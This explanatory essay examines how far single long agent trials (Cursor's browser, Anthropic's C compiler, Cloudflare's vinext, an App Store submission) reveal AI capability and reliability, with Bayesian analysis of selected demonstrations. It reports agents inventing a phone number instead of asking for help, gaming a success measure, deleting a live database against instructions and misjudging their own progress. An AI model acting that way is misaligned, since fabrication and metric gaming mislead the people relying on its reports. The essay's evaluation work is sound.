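Most of Lin's account is about getting the agents to work together. At first they all had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. They held their claims for too long, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Lin then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which each finished one task at a time. Another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

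Cursor made the code public so people could test the claim, but at first many couldn't get the browser to run. The project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Lin's team fixed this within a few days, and the software developer Simon Willison got the browser working on his Mac. In a post with the same title as Lin's, Willison (2026) reports that Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from some badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. He found the result very impressive, though he didn't expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon. A tester's verdict could depend on the day of the test, because the agents sometimes left the code incomplete before it worked again, according to a Hacker News reply apparently from Lin.

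Cursor's chief executive had also said that the agents wrote the browser's engine from scratch, including the part that reads HTML, the language of web pages. But the forum user nindalf found that the browser's list of outside components included html5ever, an HTML reader that people had written for an earlier browser project called Servo. The list also included ready-made components for reading style sheets and running JavaScript. Willison thought the obvious glitches proved that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine. Both can be right if the agents wrote the code that lays out and draws a page but borrowed the code that reads it.

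A million lines of code is also less of an achievement than it sounds. A developer who calls himself embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that he tried the task with a single Codex agent. In three days, according to Willison (2026), they produced a 20,000-line browser that displays web pages without any of the usual outside Rust components. The two browsers may differ in what they can do, but the comparison suggests that much of Cursor's code and perhaps most of its agents were unnecessary for a basic browser.

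Nobody outside Cursor knows what the project cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that it used about 3 billion tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure and charge for model use) and cost $10,000 to $50,000. But Lin writes that the agents used "trillions of tokens" toward a single goal. At the same price per token, even one trillion would cost $3 million to $17 million.

### Anthropic's compiler

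Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, disclosed much more about a project he ran in February, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. The 100,000-line result can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* adds that the compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites and can compile and run the game Doom. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up another compiler's code during the work, although the model may have read some in training.

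Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. Its programs run less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Its tools for the last steps of the process were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. On one kind of processor, Linux needs a piece of start-up code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to over 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this piece instead. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

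The agents wrote the code unattended, but they depended heavily on Carlini's preparation, most of which went into the tests and the feedback they received. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference compiler. A new program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it failed, the program recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again until it had narrowed down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

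Kapoor and colleagues describe Carlini's role as "monitoring", which seems to understate it, because the agents couldn't get past the kernel until he had this idea. The idea also worked only because a correct C compiler already existed. A team writing a new kind of program would have no correct version to compare against, so the result is weaker evidence that agents can write original software than that they can rebuild something familiar.

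Soon after the release, a user reported that the compiler failed on "hello world", the standard beginner's program, a complaint that Kapoor and colleagues mention in the essay version of their paper. A compiler can handle Linux and still fail on this program because the kernel doesn't use the standard C library and "hello world" does. A fault in finding the library's files on a user's computer would therefore break "hello world" without affecting the kernel. Such a fault may be easy to repair, but the failure occurred in the most ordinary use of a compiler, and neither the test suites nor the kernel had exposed it.

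Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In a passage Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might produce. That is well below the standard of GCC but far above what most people expected of an agent a year earlier, which probably explains why enthusiasts and critics disagreed so sharply about the same code.

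Kapoor and colleagues think the disagreement arose partly because neither Carlini nor Cursor made clear what they were measuring. That criticism seems to apply more to Cursor than to Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to find out what models can "just barely achieve" now, to prepare for what they will do reliably later. So by his own account, the compiler is evidence of capability, not reliability.

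### Cloudflare's framework

Next.js, made by Vercel, is a popular framework, a set of ready-made parts for building websites. In February 2026 an engineering manager at Cloudflare, a competitor of Vercel, used Claude to write a replacement called vinext in about a week. Faulkner says in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that vinext covers 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers. In his tests vinext built a sample website up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js, though he cautions that he tested only one site.

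Faulkner says he spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task after another over more than 800 sessions. Some of the results were "just wrong", and he regularly had to correct its course. He says the job suited an agent unusually well because Next.js has thorough documentation and thousands of tests he could copy, and because another project, Vite, already handled much of the hard work. He thinks the project wouldn't have gone nearly as well if any one of these had been missing.

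A site can fail because of one missing function, so vinext's 94% coverage doesn't mean that 94% of websites would work. If a site used 20 functions chosen at random, the chance that vinext covered all of them would be 0.94^20, or about 29%. Real sites mostly use the common functions, which Faulkner probably covered first, so the true share should be much higher.

The more serious problems were in the functions that vinext did cover. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an audit by a company that sells an AI security scanner. The scanner reported 45 possible faults within a day or so of the announcement, and a researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand and rated four as critical. The worst could give one visitor another visitor's session cookie, the code that keeps a person logged in. This happened only when a site handled several requests at once, and vinext's tests sent one request at a time.

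Another fault let strangers into pages that required a login. Web addresses can contain coded characters, which a server has to decode. Next.js decodes an address once, but vinext did so twice and ran the login check in between. A visitor could request "/%2561dmin", which became "/%61dmin" after the first decoding. That didn't match "/admin", so the check let it through, and the second decoding turned it into "/admin". According to Hacktron, each piece of code was correct on its own, but the pieces used different versions of the address.

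PentesterLab (2026) reports that Vercel's security team found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Both auditors had something to gain, since Vercel competes with Cloudflare and Hacktron was advertising its product. But Hacktron published working examples of its attacks, and Cloudflare fixed the problems. The audit shows that the software wasn't safe to use despite 94% coverage and more than 2,000 passing tests, although Cloudflare already had a customer running it on a government website. It doesn't show that Claude writes less secure code than a person would, because Hacktron also says that first versions written by people are just as fragile.

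*Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the first beta version (a trial release, usually the last stage before a finished product) appeared about 20 weeks after the announcement. It still built sites faster than Next.js, but Next.js responded faster from a cold start. Cloudflare had introduced vinext in February as a "drop-in replacement" for Next.js. A later version of the project's description, which the website Best of JS reproduces, calls it "not yet a drop-in replacement for every application". The week of work in the headline therefore produced a good prototype, but making it dependable took at least several more months.

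### An app in Apple's store

For the CRUX project's first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they wanted to test everything except the programming. The agent had to obtain digital certificates, post a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's forms and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers.

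The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold and had its own virtual Mac, email account and Apple developer account. The researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that they would count every avoidable request for help. It could freely hand off obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The trial would count as a success if the app was published.

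The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the paperwork and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times. Three times, it was because Apple's rules require a person for steps such as two-factor login, and once, someone had to restart OpenClaw after it crashed. Only the fifth was the agent's fault. It had lost track of the login details the researchers had given it, and asked for help. When a team member suggested reusing the earlier details, the agent found a stored access key and carried on.

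The researchers later noticed another error in the logs. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their warning about avoidable requests encouraged it to make something up. Such unpredictability makes an agent hard to leave unsupervised, because a user can't tell in advance when it will ask for missing information and when it will invent it.

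Apple's approval was a lenient test. The reviewers let through the false phone number, a screenshot with obvious formatting errors and a sound switch that does nothing. They raised no objections, so the trial didn't show whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

The total cost of about $1,000 is also misleading, because writing and submitting the app cost $25 and nearly all of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes, or 2,880 times in ten days. OpenClaw's normal setting of every 30 minutes would have meant 480 checks. Partway through, without being asked, the agent began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

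Setting up the accounts, the virtual Mac and the logging took people about eight hours and another $50, and the team did two dry runs that stopped before submission. For one app, people worked more than ten times as long as the agent. But a spammer would need this setup only once and could then submit thousands of apps at roughly $25 each. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

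One success in one full attempt rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. The trial is good evidence that an agent could do this job in early 2026, and an early warning for Apple, but an agent that succeeds one time in five could easily have produced the same result. The logs add some information about reliability. The agent made two mistakes in under an hour of real work and ten days of waiting, and neither mistake stopped the app from being published.

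### Trials that people repeated

Some long trials have run more than once with newer models, which makes it possible to look for improvement. In February 2025 Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red in public, and it spent about 80 hours stuck in a cave called Mt. Moon. Most children finish the game in around 25 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

Carlini's compiler was also a repeated test, because he had given the same project to each of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6's could compile Linux. This series is better evidence of progress than the final compiler alone, because the task stayed the same and Carlini reported the weaker results along with the strong one. However, he may have become better at preparing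 the tests, which would also have helped the later models.

In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs started Project Vend, which put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. Anthropic reported that a second phase, with newer models and more locations, made a profit every week. But when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* set out to trick the agent, they talked it into giving away its stock. Andon Labs has since given another Claude agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the power to hire staff.

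The profits suggest that the whole system improved, but they weren't due to the models alone, because the organisers had also changed the setting between phases and worked on the earlier faults. The journalists' success bears on a different sense of "unreliable", since an agent that makes money in an ordinary week can still lose everything to one determined customer.

AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat. Their goals have included raising money for charity, organising events and finding subscribers for a newsletter. Through much of 2025, they invented facts, misjudged their own progress, got stuck in loops and tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better and could keep a project going for weeks, though they still had trouble with buttons and menus. The tasks changed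 as well as the models, so the improvement is hard to measure. One of AI Digest's staff also co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, so their summary isn't fully independent. Still, in both Project Vend and AI Village, agents from early to mid-2025 often failed at everyday jobs, as *AI 2027* predicted, and later agents did better.

### Stories of failure

People also select which failures to publicize. The Replit assistant that deleted a live database became famous because the deletion was shocking, while the press doesn't report on agents that leave databases intact. Anthropic and the magazine *Futurism* each picked the part of Project Vend's second phase that suited them. Anthropic reported weekly profits, and *Futurism* ran a headline about an AI that went bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

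The well-documented Replit failure shows that an agent with permission to delete a live database can do so against instructions, which refutes the claim that an instruction is a sufficient safeguard. It also points to a remedy, since a company can take away the permission without waiting for a better model. But it doesn't show how often agents do this, or whether newer ones do it less.

Collecting many such stories doesn't solve the problem, because

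reported incidents = number of uses × share that go wrong × share that someone reports

Suppose people use an agent a million times in a year, one use in 100,000 ends in disaster, and half of the disasters become public, producing five reports. The next year people use it 20 million times, the disaster rate falls to one in 500,000, and half of the disasters still become public. There are now 20 reports, so the agent seems four times as dangerous, even though each use is only a fifth as likely to end in disaster. The opposite mistake could happen if companies started to hide their accidents. An incident count shows the total harm that has come to light, which matters to a regulator, but estimating the failure rate also requires the number of uses and some idea of how many incidents go unreported.

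Choosing the tasks before knowing the results gives a fairer picture. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave agents three tasks from his own job: copying an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article on AI progress, and moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents partly succeeded at copying the page and moving the article, but they invented data and failed at some basic operations on the screen. Three tasks from one person's job are a tiny sample, but no advertiser or critic picked them to get a particular result.

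### How to report a single trial

Almost every trial that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a cost reported alongside the result. They recommend that evaluators provide all four. They also advise holding dry runs to find faults in the set-up and having a second agent monitor the first as it works. Such monitoring might have caught the false phone number before it reached Apple.

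The record of human help is probably the most valuable of these, because help can decide the outcome. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed, producing solutions that gamed the measure of success. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the resulting network could do kinds of calculation that were absent from its training. A report on that run would have been badly misleading if it had left out the guidance.

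Evaluators should also decide beforehand what help they will allow, as CRUX did. Otherwise they can call any obstacle incidental once the agent has run into it. Even with rules, some cases are unclear. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the OpenClaw crash on the software rather than the agent, which they admit was a judgement call. The distinction may not matter to a customer who has to restart the system.

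Public logs let outsiders check such decisions, but the logs of a long trial can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person about two and a half years to read full-time. Evaluators therefore use other AI models to search the logs, and these models can miss things. Publishing the details also makes a trial harder to repeat, because a later agent with internet access may find the earlier run and copy it.

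Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't fairly rank agents. With one or two runs each, luck could easily matter more than ability. Experts have to judge the results, success is often a matter of degree, and a success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting success rates for a given budget where this is affordable, but it rarely will be when a run costs $20,000, as it did for the compiler.

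None of their recommendations requires evaluators to announce a trial in advance or to report the ones they abandon. A company could follow all of them and still run ten well-documented trials and publish only the best one. CRUX has some protection against this, since it says it makes its plans public, and it published the shadow evaluations in which both papers were rejected. Companies that demonstrate their own products rarely do either.

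## How much weight a selected demonstration deserves

Bayes' rule shows how far a demonstration should change an observer's mind when its publisher may have picked it from many attempts. For two rival hypotheses about an agent,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable under both, so it should not change anyone's view of which is more likely.

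### Announced and selected successes

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task either 90% or 30% of the time, and an observer thinks both rates are equally likely. The company announces in advance that the agent will attempt the task, and the agent succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the chance that its success rate is 90% rises from 50% to 75%. A failure would have given a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one-seventh, and lowered that chance to 12.5%.

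Now suppose the company makes ten attempts in private and publishes one success. The observer learns only that at least one attempt in ten succeeded. That is all but certain for the 90% agent, and for the 30% agent it has a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The likelihood ratio is

1 / (1 − 0.7^10) = 1.03

and the chance that this is the better agent rises from 50% to 50.7%.

The same video is still good evidence against a success rate of 1%. An agent with that rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts only 9.6% of the time, so the ratio is about 10. The table shows how both ratios fall as the number of hidden attempts grows.

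| Attempts behind one published success | 90% against 30% | 90% against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 90 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 34 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

A selected success is evidence that an agent can do a task, but almost no evidence of how often it does. If the success was selected from 100 attempts, even the evidence that the agent can do the task is weak, because an agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one success to publish.

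A video of one success is compatible with either seven successes in ten attempts or only one, so publishing the full count would make the evidence much stronger. Seven successes in ten would favour the 90% agent over the 30% agent by about 6 to 1, while exactly one would favour the 30% agent by more than 13 million to 1.

Usually the observer doesn't know the number of attempts and has to guess. The right method is to average the probabilities, not the ratios. If one attempt and ten attempts seem equally likely, the 90% agent produces a published success with probability (0.9 + 1)/2 = 95%, and the 30% agent with probability (0.3 + 0.97)/2 = 64%. The ratio is about 1.5. (Averaging 3 and 1.03 would give 2, which is too generous to the company.)

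Selection can happen even if every publisher is honest. If 200 teams each make one attempt at something that works 2% of the time, about four will succeed. Those four can truthfully report that it worked the first time, and people on social media will share their stories and ignore the other 196. For a reader who hears only about the successes, the relevant number of attempts is 200.

A company can also choose which task to show. Suppose an agent always completes 5% of tasks and never completes the others. If its maker tries 50 different tasks, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one success. An agent that always completes 80% of tasks is almost certain to produce one, so a demonstrated success favours the better agent by only 1.08 to 1. Repeating the demonstrated task can expose a lucky run, but it doesn't help here because both agents will succeed again every time. If the observer instead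 picks a new task of the same kind, a success favours the better agent by 80% to 5%, or 16 to 1.

A company that announces an attempt in advance can't hide a failure, but it can still rehearse. It could practise one task for a month, adjust the scaffold until the agent nearly always succeeds, and then announce a public trial. A success would still be evidence about that task, but poor evidence about tasks the company hadn't practised.

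### Silence as bad news

A company that publishes a video but no success rate may be hiding a low one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed when buyers should draw this conclusion. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. So the seller does best to give the exact number, even when it is low.

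The same logic can force companies to disclose success rates. Suppose five companies have agents that succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and buyers know this range but not which agent is which. If all five stay silent, buyers expect 50% from each, so the companies at 70% and 90% gain by publishing. Buyers now expect an average of 30% from the silent ones, so the company at 50% publishes too. Buyers then expect 20% from the remaining two, so the company at 30% publishes, and buyers can work out that the last one has the 10% agent.

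Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't falsify it. He pointed out that the result requires buyers to be able to check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how many pieces of data the seller has, but left it open. Demonstrations usually fall into this case, because only the company knows how many times it ran the agent.

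A company's silence is much weaker evidence of a poor agent if the company may never have attempted a demonstration. Suppose the agent succeeds either 90% or 30% of the time, and the company would publish any success. If an observer knows that the company made one attempt and published nothing, the attempt failed. Failure is one-seventh as likely with the better agent as with the worse one, so it is strong evidence of a poor agent. But if there was only a 10% chance that the company tried at all, silence has a probability of 91% with the better agent and 97% with the worse one. The ratio is then 0.94, and the observer should barely change their estimate. The lack of a success rate is similarly weak evidence if the company may never have measured one.

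Grossman also assumed that disclosure costs almost nothing and that anyone can cheaply check what is disclosed. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. A claim that an agent is "90% reliable" is also too vague unless it comes with the tasks, the standard of success and the amount of help the agent received. Running Carlini's compiler project ten times would have cost about $200,000, so the lack of a success rate is hardly suspicious. A company that sells a flight-booking agent could repeat a booking on a test site hundreds of times for far less, so buyers have more reason to assume the worst if it publishes only one booking.

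Grossman argued that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers can't verify quality but can see whether a product breaks down. In his model, buyers dislike risk, and a full warranty is the best contract for both sides. Buyers refuse anything less because they infer that the seller hopes to profit from their ignorance. An agent company could offer a similar warranty by paying customers $100 for every failed task. This would cost it an average of $10 per task if its agent succeeds 90% of the time and $70 if it succeeds 30% of the time. But the argument assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's product. An agent's failures also depend on the customer, who could write vague instructions or ask for something impossible and collect the money.

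### When the best result is informative

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, perhaps for lack of time. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. This inference is much more useful when results vary in quality than when demonstrations are pass-or-fail, where the buyer learns nothing from it because no result is better than a success. If an agent misplaces half the buttons on a web page in the video a company chose as its best, the agent's usual work is probably worse.

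The best of several results can even be more informative than a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared an evaluator who sees results at random with one who sees only the highest results from a larger set. One of their examples is the French examination for teaching posts, in which a candidate draws two subjects and answers the one she prefers. In the simplest version of their model,

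result = ability + luck

and the answer depends on how luck is distributed, especially at the top.

If luck follows a normal distribution, selecting the best result can give a more precise estimate to an evaluator who knows how many results there were. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten results is about 15 points higher on average than a single result, but its standard deviation is only 5.9 points, because very lucky results are rare and the best ones bunch together. The evaluator can subtract the 15 points and get a more precise estimate than one random result would give. If luck instead follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, very lucky results are more common. The best of ten then has a standard deviation of 12.4 points, so selection makes the estimate less precise. Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection makes no difference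 if luck follows a Gumbel distribution.

The evaluator benefits only if she knows about the selection. If she thinks the company made one attempt when it made ten, she will overrate the agent by 15 points in the normal case. In one version of the model, a biased researcher secretly chooses how much data to collect, but the evaluator understands his costs and motives well enough to predict how much he collects. People who watch an AI company's demonstration rarely know enough to predict how many attempts it made.

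How a company selects a demonstration also affects how informative it is. Companies often publish any run that meets some quality standard, rather than the best of a set number of runs. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when luck is normally distributed, an evaluator always learns less from a result that had to exceed a fixed cutoff than from a random one, and even less as the cutoff rises. So a demonstration published because it was "good enough" can be less informative than the best of ten runs.

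The theorems don't cover pass-or-fail results, which violate an assumption about the distribution of luck, but we can use the example of agents with success rates of 90%, 30% and 1% to answer the same question. Suppose an observer thinks two success rates are equally likely and must decide which is correct after a single test. The company either announces and makes one attempt, or announces ten attempts and reports only whether any succeeded. The table shows how often the observer would be right in each case.

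| Which rate is correct? | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 30% | 80% | 51% |
| 30% or 1% | 65% | 94% |

The best of ten attempts is almost useless for telling a good agent from a mediocre one, but it is much better than a single attempt for telling a mediocre agent from one that can hardly do the task. The 30% agent usually fails a single attempt, so it looks just like the 1% agent. If the observer knows the number of attempts and would hear if all of them had failed, selection makes a demonstration a better test of whether an agent can do a task at all, but a worse test of how reliably it does so.

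### A benchmark's own error

A benchmark avoids much of this selection because it reports the result on every task. Its tasks may still differ from the work people care about, which is a problem of construct validity. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the result can be either an overestimate or an underestimate.

Benchmark scores can be too high because any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Harbor, a platform that runs both benchmarks and training. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because the training tasks can closely resemble them. The pressure to score well can also make a model worse at its job. Always guessing raises the score on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor would prefer a model that admits when it doesn't know. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of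 real work, such as unclear requests and unexpected events.

Benchmark scores can be too low because the budget is spread over hundreds of tasks, leaving little for each. Agents also fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often they can use a website, or a fragile button. A person can step in during a single trial, but that is impractical across hundreds of runs. Kapoor and colleagues add that benchmark designers often discover a flaw only after a stronger model exploits it. The designers must then publish a new version and rerun the older models, which can take months.

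Adding tasks corrects none of this. If an agent's true success rate on the benchmark's kind of task is p, then with n independent tasks

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which shrinks as n grows. The gap between the benchmark and real work stays the same. Suppose an agent's true rate is 80% on benchmark tasks but 60% in the field. Combining the two errors as √(standard error² + gap²) gives the typical error of the benchmark as a measure of field performance.

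| Tasks in the benchmark | Standard error | Typical error for field performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 20.4 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 20.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 20.0 points |

An estimate from six tasks drawn at random from the real work would also have a standard error of 20 points, since √(0.6 × 0.4/6) = 0.2. In this example, it would be as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 tasks chosen for convenience, provided that the six are a truly random sample and someone judges the results correctly.

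### From a benchmark score to a field estimate

A forecaster can correct a score by multiplying it by a discount, the number of real successes per success on the benchmark:

field success rate = benchmark score × discount

Suppose an agent scores 80% on 500 programming problems. METR's maintainer study implies multiplying that score by about 0.6 to estimate the agent's success rate in the field, but the study tested first drafts by 2025 models on one benchmark. A cautious forecaster might give a 50% chance to a multiplier of 0.6 and 25% each to 0.4 and 0.8. The possible field success rates are then 32%, 48% and 64%, with an average of 48% and a standard deviation of about 11.4 points, including sampling error. Increasing the benchmark to 50,000 problems would only reduce the standard deviation to 11.3 points.

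Measuring the discount would be much more useful. If experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen solutions that passed the tests and accepted 60, the standard deviation of the field estimate would fall to about 4 points. The review would correct only for a lenient grader, so the estimate would still be too high if the problems were tidier than real work.

A single discount below 1 can only lower a score. To allow for errors in both directions, let a be the share of benchmark successes that would also succeed in the field, and b the share of benchmark failures that would succeed there with a larger budget or a little help. Then

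field success rate = score × a + (1 − score) × b

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, an 80% score becomes 53%, but a 20% score becomes 32%. The benchmark overstates ability above a score of about 38% and understates it below. The exact threshold depends on the invented values of a and b, but the pattern should hold widely, because a high score includes many successes that could be false, while a low score includes many failures that could be incidental.

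Whether a failure is incidental also depends on the user. Someone who wants to know what an agent could do at its best should ignore a failure caused by a CAPTCHA that a person can solve in seconds, but a company that wants the agent to work unattended overnight should count that failure and use a lower b.

The discount can change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. If a score rises from 60% to 80% while the discount falls from 0.8 to 0.6, field performance stays at 48%. Training aimed at the benchmark could have this effect. A forecaster who measured the discount once, for an old model, would wrongly conclude that agents were improving quickly at real work.

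### Early warnings and claims about reliability

Kapoor and colleagues defend single long trials mainly as early warnings. Agents may soon do cheaply and routinely what they can do today only with a large budget and some help, and an average success rate can hide these early successes. On a benchmark, AI's record on the Erdős problems would appear as a failure rate above 90%, although a few of those problems now have solutions. The average can be especially misleading about misuse. If an agent that costs $25 per attempt got a spam app past a store's reviewers only 5% of the time, each accepted app would cost $500, which some spammers might be willing to pay.

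An uncertain early warning can be worth acting on when the response is cheap. Suppose an app store can spend $1 million on better checks to avoid a $10 million flood of spam. The checks are worth buying if the chance of the flood is above 10%. Before any demonstration, the store thinks there is a 5% chance that agents succeed at 30% of submissions and a 95% chance that they succeed at 1%. The higher rate would be enough to cause the flood. A published success selected from ten attempts is about 10 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it raises the chance of the higher rate from 5% to about 35%. The store should now buy the checks, even though it still thinks the lower rate is more likely.

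The case for systematic measurement is just as strong when deciding whether to rely on an agent. A company deciding whether an agent can handle refunds alone needs to distinguish between high success rates, such as 90% and 99%. A selected success has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 between those rates, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit. They also cite the statistician David Donoho, who called shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" of 50 years of progress in AI because they gave researchers a common target.

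Kapoor and colleagues note that a benchmark is still useful for measuring reliability and cost after the leading agents have nearly maxed out their scores. If two agents both score 98%, the score can't distinguish them, but repeated runs and changes to the instructions might. These tests would measure how often an agent fails at work it is known to be capable of, which is close to what most customers want to know.

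The two positions differ mainly on how soon reliability follows capability. If it always followed within a year, a demonstration would be a fairly good forecast of dependable agents. Later models have done better at several tasks that people repeated, such as Pokémon and the C compiler. But those results were also single successes or improved prototypes, and they don't show how long it takes to get from 90% to 99.9% reliability. For now, a demonstration justifies modest preparation much more readily than handing over important work.

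### Matching the evidence to the question

One verified success is enough to show that a task is possible. The observer should check the finished product and the record of human help before considering the success rate. Failures are weaker evidence, because ten announced failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, and only for that agent, scaffold and budget.

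The usual success rate calls for a benchmark of similar work, a discount and then a sample of real tasks. A forecaster can combine them by working out how many real tasks the discounted score is worth. If the estimate has mean m and standard deviation s, a common approximation (which treats the uncertain rate as a beta distribution) is

equivalent number of real tasks = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

For the earlier estimate of 48% with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, this comes to about 18. The 500 benchmark problems therefore deserve about as much weight as 18 tasks drawn at random from the job. If the agent then succeeds at 26 of 40 real tasks, the combined estimate is

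(18 × 0.48 + 26) / (18 + 40) = 60%

The real tasks already count for more than the benchmark. A selected video adds almost nothing to this estimate and is best left out. If the user needs the same task to work every time, some of the 40 trials should repeat the same task.

Whether an agent is safe to run unsupervised depends on its rare, severe failures, so its average success rate is a poor guide. The best evidence is a long record of realistic work without such failures, including under deliberate attack if strangers will be able to give the agent instructions. A published disaster needs as much caution as a published success, because its weight depends on how many uses it was drawn from. In 1,000 uses, at least one disaster is about 630 times more likely if the disaster rate is one in 1,000 than if it is one in a million, so a single report from a small pilot is alarming. In a million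 uses, at least one disaster is virtually certain at the higher rate and 63% likely at the lower one. That is only 1.6 times more likely, so a single report is weak evidence of the higher rate.

Forecasting when a capability will be widely used requires both a verified demonstration, which gives a starting point, and the trend in time horizons, which gives a rough delay. Suppose an agent completes a long programming task one time in 20, and horizons at every success rate double every four months. By the formulas fitted to METR's data, agents would reach 50% success on tasks of that length after about eight months if the hazard is constant, or 14 months if it falls as it does for a typical agent. Going from 50% to 80% has taken roughly another seven to ten months. If the demonstrated agent already succeeded one time in five, reaching 50% would take only five to eight months, so the date is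 also uncertain when the number of attempts is undisclosed.

These delays come from software tasks that a program can grade, and the formulas are less dependable at low success rates. Reaching 80% success doesn't guarantee wide use, because people may still have to check the work, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that adoption tends to lag behind what AI can do. A forecaster should therefore treat the calculated date as the time to start looking for repeat customers, falling costs per accepted result and users who have stopped checking every output because failures have become rare.
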